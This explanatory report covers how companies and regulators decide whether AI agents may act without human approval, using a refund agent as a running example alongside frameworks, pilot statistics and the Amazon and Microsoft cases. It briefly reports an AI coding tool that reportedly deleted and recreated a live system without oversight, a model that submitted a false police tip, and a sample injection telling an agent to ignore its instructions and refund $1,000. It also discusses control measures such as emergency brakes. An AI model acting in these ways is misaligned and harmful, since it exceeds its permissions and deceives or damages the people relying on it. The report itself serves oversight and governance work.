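# How organizations and regulators decide whether AI systems may act autonomously

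## What is being approved, and by whom

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps by using tools or taking actions, not only by producing text. Agents already write software and answer customers, and governments are working out how to use them in public services. Before an agent may act without a person checking each step, a person or body, here called a gatekeeper, usually has to agree. The gatekeeper may be a company's risk committee, a procurement officer, a bank's model validators, an insurer or a regulator. The gatekeeper grants autonomy, which is the extent to which the agent may act without a person approving the action first. *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), by an OECD working group, describes a person who sets the goal and the boundaries but no longer directs each step.

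A retailer might use an AI agent to handle complaints about parcels that never came or goods that arrived broken. The agent reads each message, looks up the order and recommends a refund or a refusal. A clerk checks the recommendation and releases any refund. The retailer might then want the agent to release refunds of up to $200 itself.

Requests like this are ordinary. In a forum post, *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200*, a programmer building a support agent for Shopify shops described nearly the same plan. It included a hard cap on each payment, an automatic pause after a run of errors and a receipt for every action. The programmer wanted to make merchants comfortable giving up manual approval. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists refund approval among the jobs that suit an agent, because it calls for judgment and has many exceptions.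 OpenAI also advises handing large refunds to a person, according to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*.

The retailer is the deployer, the organization that puts the system to use. A developer builds the model or the system, and a vendor sells it. Sometimes one firm does both, and sometimes a vendor builds its product on another developer's model. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), adds the firms that supply tools, such as the connection to a payment system. IMDA holds that the deployer stays accountable for what the agent does, and advises deployers to specify in their contracts who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. (Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that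 IMDA revised the guidance in May 2026, adding case studies and industry feedback.) The gatekeeper for the refund agent might be the retailer's finance director. An insurer that covers the losses may be a second gatekeeper.

### Permission belongs to a use

Asking the vendor whether the model is safe won't settle the finance director's decision. OpenAI describes an agent as a model, tools and instructions, so the same model could drive an agent that only looks up orders or one that pays out money. IMDA separates an agent's action-space, the range of actions open to it, from its freedom to decide when and how to act. The retailer's request changes both, since the agent gains a payment tool and no longer needs a clerk's consent for every payment. On IMDA's scale of human involvement, people would go from approving every payment to approving only those above a preset amount. One step further,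 they would only observe, perhaps with an audit afterwards.

Safety engineers are used to thinking this way. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes "downstream" safety, which concerns a system in its context of use (for a self-driving car, the road layout and speed limits), from "upstream" work on frontier models, which concerns dangers that reach beyond any one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further in 2024, arguing in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, safety questions cannot be answered by looking at a model alone. Their main concern was misuse. A phishing email looks like any other email, and the harm lies in the page it links to, which the model has no access to. They thought the argument was weaker for accidents and hostile inputs,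 the most likely failures for a refund agent. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, rejected the blanket claim, arguing that some safety measures do belong at the level of the model.

The refund agent fits the milder view. OpenAI's guide includes a sample attack in which a customer tells the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. How often an agent obeys such a message depends partly on its model. A cap in the payment tool would limit the retailer's loss when the agent does obey, but testing the model alone would not show whether the tool has one.

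*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that AI systems with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. The team, mostly at Scale AI, ran 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audit cases. In each case, the agent searched a patient's record to answer a question such as whether kidney injury followed a CT scan within 48 hours. An oversight policy then determined which answers were accepted without review and which went to a clinician. Working alone, two of the systems were 72.8% and 72.5% accurate. To reach 76% with human help, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the second 29.6%. A deployer needs to know whether it can identify the wrong answers in time, which an accuracy score does not measure. The study covered a single workflow with a modest target, so the size of the difference may not carry over to other tasks, such as refunds.

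### Five questions

Permissions differ a great deal between a shop and a hospital, but the same five questions apply to each.

1. **What may the system do?** The retailer might allow refunds of up to $200, on its own orders, in one country, through one payment tool. Stated bounds of this kind, on tasks, data, tools, spending, places and hours, are the operating limits.
2. **Who signs?** Some risk remains after every precaution, and IMDA leaves each organization to judge whether it can tolerate that remainder. A named person's signed decision to proceed anyway is a risk acceptance.
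3. **What evidence does the gatekeeper demand?** An acceptance criterion is a condition that the applicant must show to hold before the gatekeeper says yes, for instance that the agent makes at most one wrong refund in a thousand. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, recommend framing criteria around outcomes over many runs, because an agent may handle the same request differently the next time.
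4. **What conditions come with the yes?** The commonest is human approval, a requirement that a person consent to an action or decision before it takes effect. The retailer would keep it for refunds above $200. IMDA warns that approvers tire of alerts and come to over-trust a system that has behaved well, so this condition needs checking too.
5. **What ends the permission?** It might lapse on a fixed date, when the vendor changes the model, or when a month's losses pass a set sum. Huo and colleagues want procedures for undoing the agent's work in place before it starts.

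### Kinds of evidence

The third question takes up most of a gatekeeper's time. The material that applicants bring falls into six broad kinds.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor documents | What the vendor will commit to in writing | Whether the system behaves that way |
| Certificates | That an outside body found certain controls in place on a certain date | How often the agent errs on this deployer's work |
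| Laboratory tests | How the system handles chosen cases, including rare and hostile ones | How it handles the mix of cases that real customers bring |
| Comparison with human performance | Whether the agent does better or worse than people on the same cases | Whether either is good enough |
| Pilots (trials limited in scale and time, before full approval) | How the agent performs on the deployer's own cases and tools | Rare failures, or what happens after the trial |
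| Operating records | What went wrong in real use, so far as anyone noticed | How a changed system will behave, or anything at all before the first approval |

Who produced the evidence matters as much as what kind of evidence it is. Independent review, by someone who did not build the system and does not profit from its use, can strengthen any kind of evidence in the table.

Laboratory tests call for particular caution. Huo and colleagues find no widely accepted measure of how thoroughly a test suite exercises an agent, though such measures exist for conventional software. They also cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only about 7–8% of tests dealt with security, performance, resilience and similar requirements, which are much of what a gatekeeper worries about. An agent can also reach a correct result through unacceptable steps. For example, a refund agent might pay the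 right sum after opening another customer's file, a failure visible only in the log of its steps.

Even with good evidence, a gatekeeper can approve a system it should have stopped or refuse one it should have approved. After a wrongful approval, the agent might pay fraudsters or turn away customers with a fair claim. After a wrongful refusal, customers wait two days for refunds they could have had in a minute, and clerks go on checking recommendations that were right. Wrongful approvals tend to produce complaints and recorded losses, but wrongful refusals seldom leave any record, since nobody files an incident report about a slow refund. A stricter criterion makes wrongful approvals rarer but wrongful refusals more common, so reducing both at once requires better evidence. The two mistakes rarely do equal harm or affect the same people.

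### How much a clean pilot proves

Suppose the retailer runs a pilot in which the agent handles 250 refunds, and a clerk checks every one and finds no mistakes. The agent may still make mistakes. Surgeons once inferred that new keyhole operations did not cause a complication because they had not yet seen one, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of a rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If a complication has not occurred in *n* patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is larger than 30.

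If the agent fails independently on each refund with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean run has a one-in-twenty chance when (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

For 250 clean refunds, the bound is 3/250, or 1.2%. This is the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with the evidence. The true rate may be far lower, but may still be uncomfortably high. An agent that gets one refund in 200 wrong would still complete a pilot of 250 without an error more than a quarter of the time.

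If the acceptance criterion is at most one failure in 1,000, the rule calls for about 3,000 trials without a failure. A shop that handles 50 refunds a day would finish the small pilot in a week and the large one in two months. A single failure makes the trial much longer. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing automated control policies, gives figures for a looser target, a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence: 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. By the same arithmetic, one wrong refund would raise the number of trials the retailer needs from 3,000 to about 4,700.

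Whether a 1.2% failure rate is good enough depends on how much harm a failure does. At 1,500 refunds a month, it means about 18 wrong ones, and with a $200 cap those cost the retailer at most $3,600. A finance director could reasonably accept that after a week's pilot, because the operating limits restrict the risk that the pilot leaves unresolved. A short pilot can't justify approving driverless cars in the same way. RAND, the American research organization, used the safety of human drivers as the benchmark for them. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports RAND's calculation that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal failure to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (three divided by 275 million).

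All of this assumes that the pilot's cases are a random sample of the cases to come, which they seldom are. A cautious retailer starts with simple orders in a quiet month, before fraudsters have learned that a machine is paying. Cases may also arrive in clumps, and 100 complaints about one faulty batch of kettles are much closer to one trial than to 100. If the agent will pay only when its confidence is high and pass the rest to a clerk, the deployer has to measure the error rate among the refunds the agent would pay. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) builds this point into its method for setting such rules.

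The count of zero may be wrong. If the checking clerk catches only half of the agent's mistakes, the bound for 250 trials doubles to 2.4%. A low rate per attempt also doesn't protect against someone who keeps trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), on tests of whether agents can complete dangerous tasks, separates evidence about single attempts from the risk of repeated attempts. If each request has a 1.2% chance of success, a fraudster who sends 100 independent requests has about a 70% chance of at least one payout.

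Changing the software weakens the inference more than any of these. The 250 trials are evidence about one combination of model, instructions and tools. If the vendor substitutes a newer model or rewrites the instructions, the old trials are evidence about the new system only to the extent that someone can argue the change made no difference. The same problem arises when a team fixes the agent after each failure and restarts the count. The team will eventually get a clean run even if the fixes do nothing, because an agent with a 1% failure rate gets through a 250-case pilot without a failure about one time in twelve.

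*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem. Li and colleagues assume that developers can fix or plan for the failures they have seen, and they estimate the chance that the next case will bring a new kind of failure. Their upper bound on that chance stays valid however often testers check it, so a team may stop testing as soon as the bound falls below a chosen threshold. The basic guarantee requires independent cases from real use. They extend it to samples drawn differently, but testers must know how the sample differs from real use, and a retailer will rarely know how its sample differs from next year's fraud.

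The rule can also be too pessimistic, because it ignores what the gatekeeper knew before the pilot began. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds may backfire when people use them in later decisions, and recommends using all the available information instead. A finance director who budgets for 1.2% losses as though that were the expected rate is making this mistake. In the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* on a mailing list for safety engineers, a contributor granted that the assumption of unchanging conditions is normally wrong but defended the calculation as a check on overconfident claims. For example, a vendor that has 250 clean refunds and advertises one error in 10,000 would need about 30,000 clean refunds to support that claim, even if conditions never changed.

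## How companies decide whether an agent may act alone

At a small retailer, the finance director could approve the refund agent after an afternoon of reading. A company with thousands of agents needs a procedure, and few companies publish theirs. Microsoft has published parts of its procedure for agents that its own staff build. Its account is also advertising, because Microsoft sells software for managing agents, but it is specific enough for readers to follow a request through the procedure.

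Much of the design is a response to the number of agents. Redmond Channel Partner (2026), a trade publication for firms that resell Microsoft products, reports that hundreds of thousands of agents operate across Microsoft. A committee that reviewed ten agents a week would need almost 400 years to review 200,000. Microsoft is trying to replace manual oversight with a system of records and controls that can handle this many agents, and it reserves closer examination for those with the broadest reach.

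### From request to withdrawal

The process begins when someone submits an agent for review. In slides on how its IT department governs agents, Microsoft describes a step that collects details about an agent and obtains approval before publication. Agent 365, the company's product for managing agents, gathers some details automatically, including the agent's owner, its intended users and the platform used to create it. A reviewer of the refund agent would also need its operating limits, such as how much money it may pay out.

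The company then assigns the request to a risk tier, which determines how much scrutiny it gets. In its guide *Riding the wave of agents washing over Microsoft with good governance*, Microsoft asks for fuller documentation of complex or far-reaching agents that belong to a team or a line of business. Their builders must show that they have thought through security and privacy. Before these agents handle potentially sensitive data, they go through much the same approval as any professionally developed application.

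The number of people who use an agent is an imperfect measure of the harm it could do. A clerk might build an agent for personal use and give it the clerk's own login, which would let it issue refunds. A company would overlook that risk if it assigned tiers by number of users rather than by the worst thing an agent could do with its tools.

Security reviewers want to know which data the agent can reach and where it can send them. Microsoft attaches sensitivity labels to files and sites, and uses them to control which connectors (links between an agent and other systems) may work with which data. Confidential data may go only to suitable storage. Microsoft estimates that a file can take its label from its site in 99% of cases, and leak-detection software has to catch the other 1%. At the retailer, such a control could stop the refund agent from copying bank details into an email even if a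 customer's message had tricked it into trying, provided someone had labeled the details correctly.

Lawyers and privacy officers look at the contract as well as the software. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed the teams behind 20 agents. One team, whose agent handles medical records, relies on an agreement that bars the model's provider from training on those records. Such a clause gives the company a remedy if the provider breaches it, but the company still has to decide which records to send.

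The next step is a pilot. Practitioners told Pan and colleagues that they release agents to their own employees first, because mistakes do less harm there and experts are close at hand. Some agents have read-only access. One of these investigates faults in a company's systems and writes bug reports, but it cannot change the systems. Other agents recommend an action that an engineer carries out. Where an agent can make changes, some teams confine it to a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, until its work passes rule-based checks. In a pilot, the retailer can compare the refund agent's recommendations with the clerks' decisions before it risks any money.

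The results go to whoever has the authority to accept the remaining risk. For the refund agent, this might be the finance director alone or a committee with members from security, legal and customer service. Huo and colleagues report that practitioners set acceptable failure rates project by project. The director or committee should set the acceptance criterion before the pilot starts, because a team that picks its threshold after seeing the results can always pick one that its agent has passed. They may also grant less than the applicant wants, for example refunds of up to $50 for three months. Raising the limit to $200 would then need a new decision, because larger refunds attract more determined fraudsters and the pilot on small ones provides little evidence about them.

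An agent's permission to act also has to end at some point. Microsoft uses user-based and attestation-based lifecycles. These terms usually mean that an agent expires with its owner's account, or that someone must periodically confirm it should continue. Both help with agents abandoned when their makers change jobs.

It is harder to notice when an agent has become less reliable. Teams told Pan and colleagues that a newer model can break an agent that worked well with the old one, so one team kept older models running alongside newer ones. Huo and colleagues add that developers inspect the logs of an agent's steps while debugging but rarely turn what they learn into automatic tests, so an old fault can return unnoticed. A retailer could partly protect itself against both problems by rerunning its pilot cases after every model change and suspending the agent's access to payments until it passed.

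### What builders report about deployed agents

Microsoft describes how approval is supposed to work, but finding out what companies actually allow requires asking the people who build and run agents. Much of the survey evidence comes from firms with a commercial interest in the subject. Pan and colleagues cite reports on organizations' readiness from consultancies such as PwC, and a survey of 1,300 professionals by LangChain, which makes tools for building agents. Other research draws on the views of business executives. Pan's team, based mainly at American universities, questioned engineers and other practitioners about particular systems.

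The team collected its data from April to November 2025. Its online survey drew 306 valid responses from people building agents, and the main analysis covers the 86 whose systems were in production or a pilot. All 47 questions were optional, so the number of answers varies a good deal from question to question. The team also held 20 interviews of 30 to 90 minutes each, covering 14 agents in production and six in pilots.

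| Subject of the question | Answers received | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Steps the agent takes before a person intervenes | 60 | Fewer than five: 47%; at most ten: 68% |
| How the team evaluates the agent (several answers allowed) | 31 | People check its output: 74%; another model judges it: 52%; fixed rules: 42% |
| Main users | 67 | Employees: 52%; outside customers: 40%; other software: 8% |
| Acceptable response time | 53 | Minutes or longer: 66% |
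| Reasons for building the agent (several answers allowed) | 66 | Productivity: 80%; fewer hours of human work: 72%; reducing risk: 12% |

The figure on steps suggests that builders tightly limit how far agents can act alone, though about a third of the agents go beyond ten steps. The 68% is based on 60 answers, so its margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way even if the respondents were a random sample of all builders.

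A count of steps is also a poor measure of autonomy, because ten searches of a help file can count as more steps than a $200 payout. The survey recorded how many steps an agent takes before its user intervenes, but users can intervene by asking another question as well as by approving an action. Its results therefore don't show what share of companies let agents act without human approval.

In 16 of the 20 cases covered by the interviews, the agent followed a workflow that people had laid out in advance. For example, one agent helps clinicians prepare requests for insurance approval. It always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, but it decides how to complete each step. Agents that served outside customers had especially tight restrictions, including mandatory human approval at critical steps. Only one team let its agent explore freely,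 and that agent ran in a sandbox with rigorous automatic checks.

Fifteen of the 20 teams tested their agents without a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with known answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring after release and A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. The other five built their own benchmarks, mostly from existing material such as logs and support tickets. Every interviewed team that used a model to judge an agent's output also used human reviewers. In some of these systems, experts checked the answers that the model judged with low confidence and a random sample of those it judged with high confidence. Without that sample, no one would review the model's high-confidence mistakes.

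Only 39% of surveyed teams compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the same work, and 26% thought that no meaningful comparison existed. Whoever approves an agent will therefore often have no figures showing whether it does better than current staff. Some errors also take a long time to detect. Teams that built AI agents for insurance learned of mistakes only through later financial losses or delays in patients' approvals, so a one-month pilot could end before anyone discovered them.

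These findings are practitioners' own reports, and Pan and colleagues leave audits of deployed systems to follow-up work. They recruited through their professional networks, an agent conference, a meetup and an online course, and the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. Accenture, Amazon, Google, IBM and SAP, which sell agents or advice about them, were among the companies whose gifts supported the research, and some of the researchers worked at IBM. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The models that teams named, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, are well behind those of late 2026, and companies may have given agents more autonomy since.

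The filter also makes approval harder to study. Because the analysis includes only systems in production or pilots, it omits every agent that a committee refused or that a team abandoned while waiting for a decision.

### What Amazon changed after its outages

Approval rules often change after something breaks. Amazon has had two such episodes, and it disputes much of the reporting on both.

In December 2025, a disruption hit AWS Cost Explorer, a spending tracker for customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. The Financial Times later attributed it to an AI coding tool. According to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's account, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let the tool make changes without oversight, and the outage lasted 13 hours. The Financial Times counted at least two outages involving Amazon's tools,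 Kiro and Amazon Q Developer. The tools reportedly had an operator's permissions, and no rule required a colleague to review their changes.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave too much access. It argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It said that the disruption occurred in one of its 39 geographic regions and that no customer had inquired about it, and it called the report of a second AWS event entirely false. GeekWire described the rebuttal as unusually pointed. Amazon nevertheless confirmed that it had added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

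The two sides disagree about whether to blame the AI, but in both accounts a person or system had too much access. That matters more than the question of blame to whoever decides whether an agent may act alone. A company may approve a coding agent for certain tasks but give it a login that can also delete a live service, so the agent has wider permissions than anyone agreed to.

The second episode involved Amazon's retail site, which suffered four high-severity incidents in a week in early March 2026, according to the Financial Times. During one six-hour incident, shoppers could not check out or see prices. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays the newspaper's report of an email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president. The new safeguards reportedly included requiring junior and mid-level engineers to have a more senior engineer sign off on their AI-assisted changes.

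Amazon denies this and says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It says that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. Amazon adds that the Financial Times has corrected some of its initial claims.

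Other internal documents complicate Amazon's denial. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites CNBC's report that Treadwell described safeguards for generative AI as not yet fully established. Treadwell also promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for the meeting and reported that someone had deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes as a factor in the incidents. "Controlled friction" does not necessarily mean sign-off by a senior engineer, so the reported sign-off rule remains in dispute. Amazon has confirmed that it introduced peer review after December, and that it made a fix and updated its internal guidance after March.

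If the sign-off rule did exist, it would apply to changes that someone had identified as AI-assisted, and an engineer who reads an agent's advice and then types the command by hand might not label the change that way. In the incident Amazon describes, a person already stood between the agent and the live system and accepted the bad advice. A second reviewer might have caught the error, particularly one who knew the wiki was out of date. A limit on how much of the site one change could affect would have reduced the damage whether or not anyone caught the error.

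Extra review also takes senior staff's time. Lukasz Olejnik, a security consultant, told Rogelberg that AI tools produce code faster but may disrupt how companies write, check and deploy it. If the tools double the number of changes but the number of qualified reviewers stays the same, each change gets half as much attention or waits longer in the queue.

### Nadella's case for an emergency brake

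On October 10, 2026, Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella argued that companies should prepare for the possibility that their AI models will fail or be taken over by an attacker. He wrote this after months of disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI about models acting in unintended ways. One Anthropic model had submitted a false tip in a police homicide case, and other incidents involved hacking, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026).

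Nadella compared advanced AI models to insiders, the employees and contractors whose access makes them dangerous if they err or if someone compromises them. Companies already give insiders an identity, limit their privileges, log what they do and contain the damage they could cause. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, reports that Nadella would treat every advanced model this way, whether its developer keeps it closed or publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Nadella says companies need to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it," and a model provider's assurances would not relieve the deployer of responsibility.

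Nadella draws seven principles from this. No important outcome should depend on a single model, and no model should check its own work. Every meaningful action should leave a human-readable record that nobody can alter. Companies should continually test whole systems, including against attacks. They should also decide for themselves what a model may access and do. Audits should not depend on the model under review. An authorized person should be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task. When something goes wrong, the company should quickly tell those affected. Nadella also wants models to show their reasoning, but he does not think this is enough, because nobody yet knows how to make a model's outputs reliably faithful.

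The company should enforce the refund agent's $200 cap in the payment system rather than in the agent's instructions. The agent should have its own login, so that the logs distinguish its refunds from a clerk's. A manager's stop button should cut off that login, because a command to stop works only if the agent obeys it.

The retailer would have to plan for two weaknesses in a brake. First, someone must notice the trouble in time, and an agent can pay out many refunds in the minutes before anyone looks. A daily spending cap of, say, $2,000 would limit the loss while the manager is asleep. Second, stopping the agent mid-task can cause errors. If it halts after paying a customer but before recording the payment, a clerk who picks up the case may pay again.

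Unlike a thousand employees, who have different weaknesses, a thousand agents that run on one model may all fall for the same trick on the same day. A company that approves agents one at a time, each with a tolerable risk, can therefore end up with a much larger combined risk than anyone accepted. Nadella's principle against depending on a single model partly addresses this problem, but different models can share a weakness.

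Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, took a different position in November, when he argued that AI safety cannot rely on an emergency brake and that companies should be bold in deploying AI (Moore, 2026, *'Get the foundation right'*). Nadella had also called for containment from the start, with the brake as one of several controls. Both executives' companies sell AI services to the businesses they are advising, and Microsoft sells a product for the kind of oversight Nadella recommends.

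### Do committees slow adoption?

Executives and vendors often complain that approval takes too long, and there is some evidence that institutions slow the adoption of AI. Roytburg cites research by Anthropic, which sells AI models, that found AI could in theory handle 94% of tasks in software and mathematical work, but people were automating only about 33%. Anthropic attributed the slow deployment partly to legal constraints and institutional problems. Those obstacles include much more than approval committees, and part of the gap may reflect tasks that AI can do in principle but not yet reliably.

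Builders put reliability ahead of compliance and governance. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 38% of practitioners ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority in development, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. These figures may understate how often committees hold agents back. When a committee sends back an agent that makes too many mistakes, its builder may well remember this as a reliability problem. The sample also leaves out builders whom committees stopped altogether.

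In five of the 20 cases covered by the interviews, companies had trouble fitting an agent into older systems with existing security and compliance requirements, which limited what it could do or where they could use it. Some teams also built their own software because security policies prohibited certain outside products. Both problems slowed the work and made the agents less useful, but the companies still put them into service.

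Some agents start work without meaningful approval. If the Financial Times is right about the December outage, AWS engineers let an AI tool change a live system without involving a second person. Microsoft uses its register to find out who owns its agents, how people are using them and where risks are emerging. A company would already know most of this if every agent had gone through a full review, so some of Microsoft's agents probably have not. Staff can now build an agent in an ordinary office program, and a committee that waits for requests will not hear about agents that staff build without submitting them.

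A slow committee may increase the number of agents running without approval. An employee who expects to wait two months for a decision has a reason to connect the agent through a personal login without telling anyone. Neither the Amazon case nor Microsoft's register shows how often this happens. To measure the delay, a researcher would need companies' records of requests, waiting times and refusals, and a search of their systems for agents missing from those records.

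Whether a delay is worth its cost depends heavily on how soon the company would notice a bad agent without a review. Suppose a committee takes two months to review the refund agent, and the review might find a fault that makes 1.2% of refunds wrong and costs up to $3,600 a month. At 1,500 refunds a month and four minutes each, clerks spend 200 hours during the delay on work the agent could have done, which costs $5,000 at $25 an hour. If the retailer would have noticed the fault within two months anyway, finding it in the review saves at most $7,200, so the review pays for itself only if the chance of finding such a fault is at least about 70%. If the fault would have run for a year, the maximum saving rises to $43,200, and a chance of about 12% can be enough.

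A company that monitors its agents closely and can withdraw permission within days can decide more quickly at the start whether to let an agent act alone. But those safeguards don't justify a quick decision about an agent that could delete a live system in its first hour.

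## Standards, certificates and insurance for AI agents

Microsoft can write and staff its own approval procedure. A small retailer with no test engineers uses outside criteria: a published framework, the vendor's certificate, a legally required assessment or an insurer's terms. The retailer is then relying partly on someone else's judgment, so it needs to know what that person examined and who paid for the work.

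### Published schemes for authorizing agents

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, gives each deployment a written record called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. The profile's seven sections cover the agent's scope, operating context, authority, controls, test evidence, monitoring and sign-offs. For the refund agent, the authority section would list refunds of up to $200 as permitted, larger refunds as conditional on a clerk's approval, and changes to a customer's bank details as prohibited. A deployment owner, who answers for the agent's results, and a risk owner, who accepts the remaining risk, both sign the profile before the agent goes live. A later change in scope, tools or authority requires a new authorization.

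The playbook also restricts an agent called by another agent to actions that both agents' records allow. Even if the refund agent could call an accounting agent that pays suppliers, it could not use that agent to pay them.

Singapore's IMDA framework lists factors that make an agent's error more harmful, such as access to sensitive data and actions that are hard to reverse. It also lists factors that make an error more likely, such as complex tasks, exposure to outside systems and an agent that another company runs. The framework does not include a form to sign or set a pass mark.

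Dayos, a Singapore automation company, told IMDA that it scores each type of internal IT request on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which include security changes. Refunds would be hard to score this way, because the sums are small but money paid to a fraudster is rarely recovered.

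*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) scores an agent and its surroundings on 12 dimensions, including tool safety, memory and human oversight. Scores run from 0, for an unmanaged risk, to 4. A rule earns a 2 if it exists only in a document and a 3 if software enforces it. Under *CAGE-1*, an agent should score at least 3 on every high-risk dimension before it goes live.

In one of Sure's examples, someone asks a finance agent to pay a supplier $75,000, and company policy requires extra approval above $50,000. The agent may prepare the payment, but the system must hold it and record why. Staff then add the approval and run the same request again to show that the approval releases the payment.

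*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) distinguishes three conditions for deploying an agent, and meeting one does not establish the others. The organization needs evidence that its technology can support the agent, permission under law, contract and its own policy, and a decision by an accountable person to accept the remaining risk.

### The refund agent under CAGE-1 and AI-GRACE

Both schemes use levels from 0 to 4 to describe how far an agent may go.

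| Level | CAGE-1 readiness | AI-GRACE independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Works only in a sandbox | Finds and presents information |
| 1 | Retrieves and summarizes approved information | Recommends; a person decides and acts |
| 2 | Prepares actions; a person approves them | Acts once a person approves each consequential action |
| 3 | Takes limited actions within set bounds | Takes a defined class of actions without individual approval |
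| 4 | Runs approved workflows under continuous monitoring, with records that staff can replay | Coordinates broader tasks under supervision |

The retailer is asking for level 3 on both scales. The scales differ at level 4, where CAGE-1 requires stronger proof and AI-GRACE grants wider authority. With better monitoring and records, an agent that never pays more than $200 could reach level 4 on CAGE-1 but stay at level 3 on AI-GRACE. A buyer therefore learns little from an advertisement for a "level 4 agent" unless the vendor names the scale.

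Suppose the payment tool enforces the $200 cap, the agent has its own login, staff can replay every refund and the pilot went well, but the retailer's contract with its card processor requires an employee to authorize each refund. The agent could score 3 or 4 on every high-risk dimension of CAGE-1 and go live. CAGE-1 doesn't include legal review, so the contract would come up only if an assessor had read it and added the employee's authorization to the required controls. Under AI-GRACE, the request would be blocked however well the agent performs, because the contract doesn't permit it to issue refunds on its own. The retailer could renegotiate the contract or keep an employee authorizing refunds.

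CAGE-1 can also be stricter than AI-GRACE. Suppose the contract allows automatic refunds, but the rule that the agent must delete disputes from its memory after 30 days is documented but not implemented. The agent's memory then scores 2, and if the assessor counts memory as high-risk, the agent should not go live. Under AI-GRACE, the assessor would record the control as only partly sufficient. The accountable person could accept that risk or authorize a version of the agent without long-term memory. But if privacy law required the deletion, AI-GRACE would also block the agent.

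AI-GRACE gives more weight to whether the agent is worth having. Its worked example is a bank assistant whose total cost per resolved request, including failed attempts and corrections, must not exceed that of the existing service. A safe refund agent that prompted many repeat complaints could fail this test. CAGE-1 also covers business value, as one of its 12 dimensions.

### Which schemes have a record of use

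AI-GRACE and CAGE-1 are proposals. The bank in AI-GRACE is fictional, and Cuneo and colleagues say nobody has yet validated the method. They want researchers to compare it with companies' ordinary practice on matched cases, and to count a justified refusal as a useful outcome. Sure presents the CAGE-1 cases as illustrations. In the payment example, several scores rise from 1 or 2 to 4 once the controls are in place, but Sure assigned both sets of scores. The World Economic Forum drew on workshops and interviews with practitioners. It calls its authorization record an early contribution and reports no results from its use.

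Singapore's framework is the most closely connected to working systems. More than 60 companies commented on the first version, and the May 2026 revision describes what some of them do. The drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, sorts agents into five levels of agency and gives those at the lower levels a quick review. By default, it also confines agents built into a vendor's software to that software. At Bank of Singapore, agents draft memos on where a customer's wealth came from, but people make every decision.

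GovTech, the government's technology agency, first gave coding agents to its own developers, for use on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It is now extending them to other agencies. GovTech found in the first phase that developers faced too many approval requests, so it let agents run some commands in a sandbox without asking.

These cases show that organizations can run agents under tiers, limits and staged rollouts, but they are weaker evidence for the framework itself. GovTech began its rollout in October 2025, before the framework launched in January 2026, according to the ministry announcement *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The organizations also tend to report time and money saved rather than errors. Dayos cut its software licensing costs by $121,000 a year, but a gatekeeper would also want to know how many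 tickets its agent got wrong.

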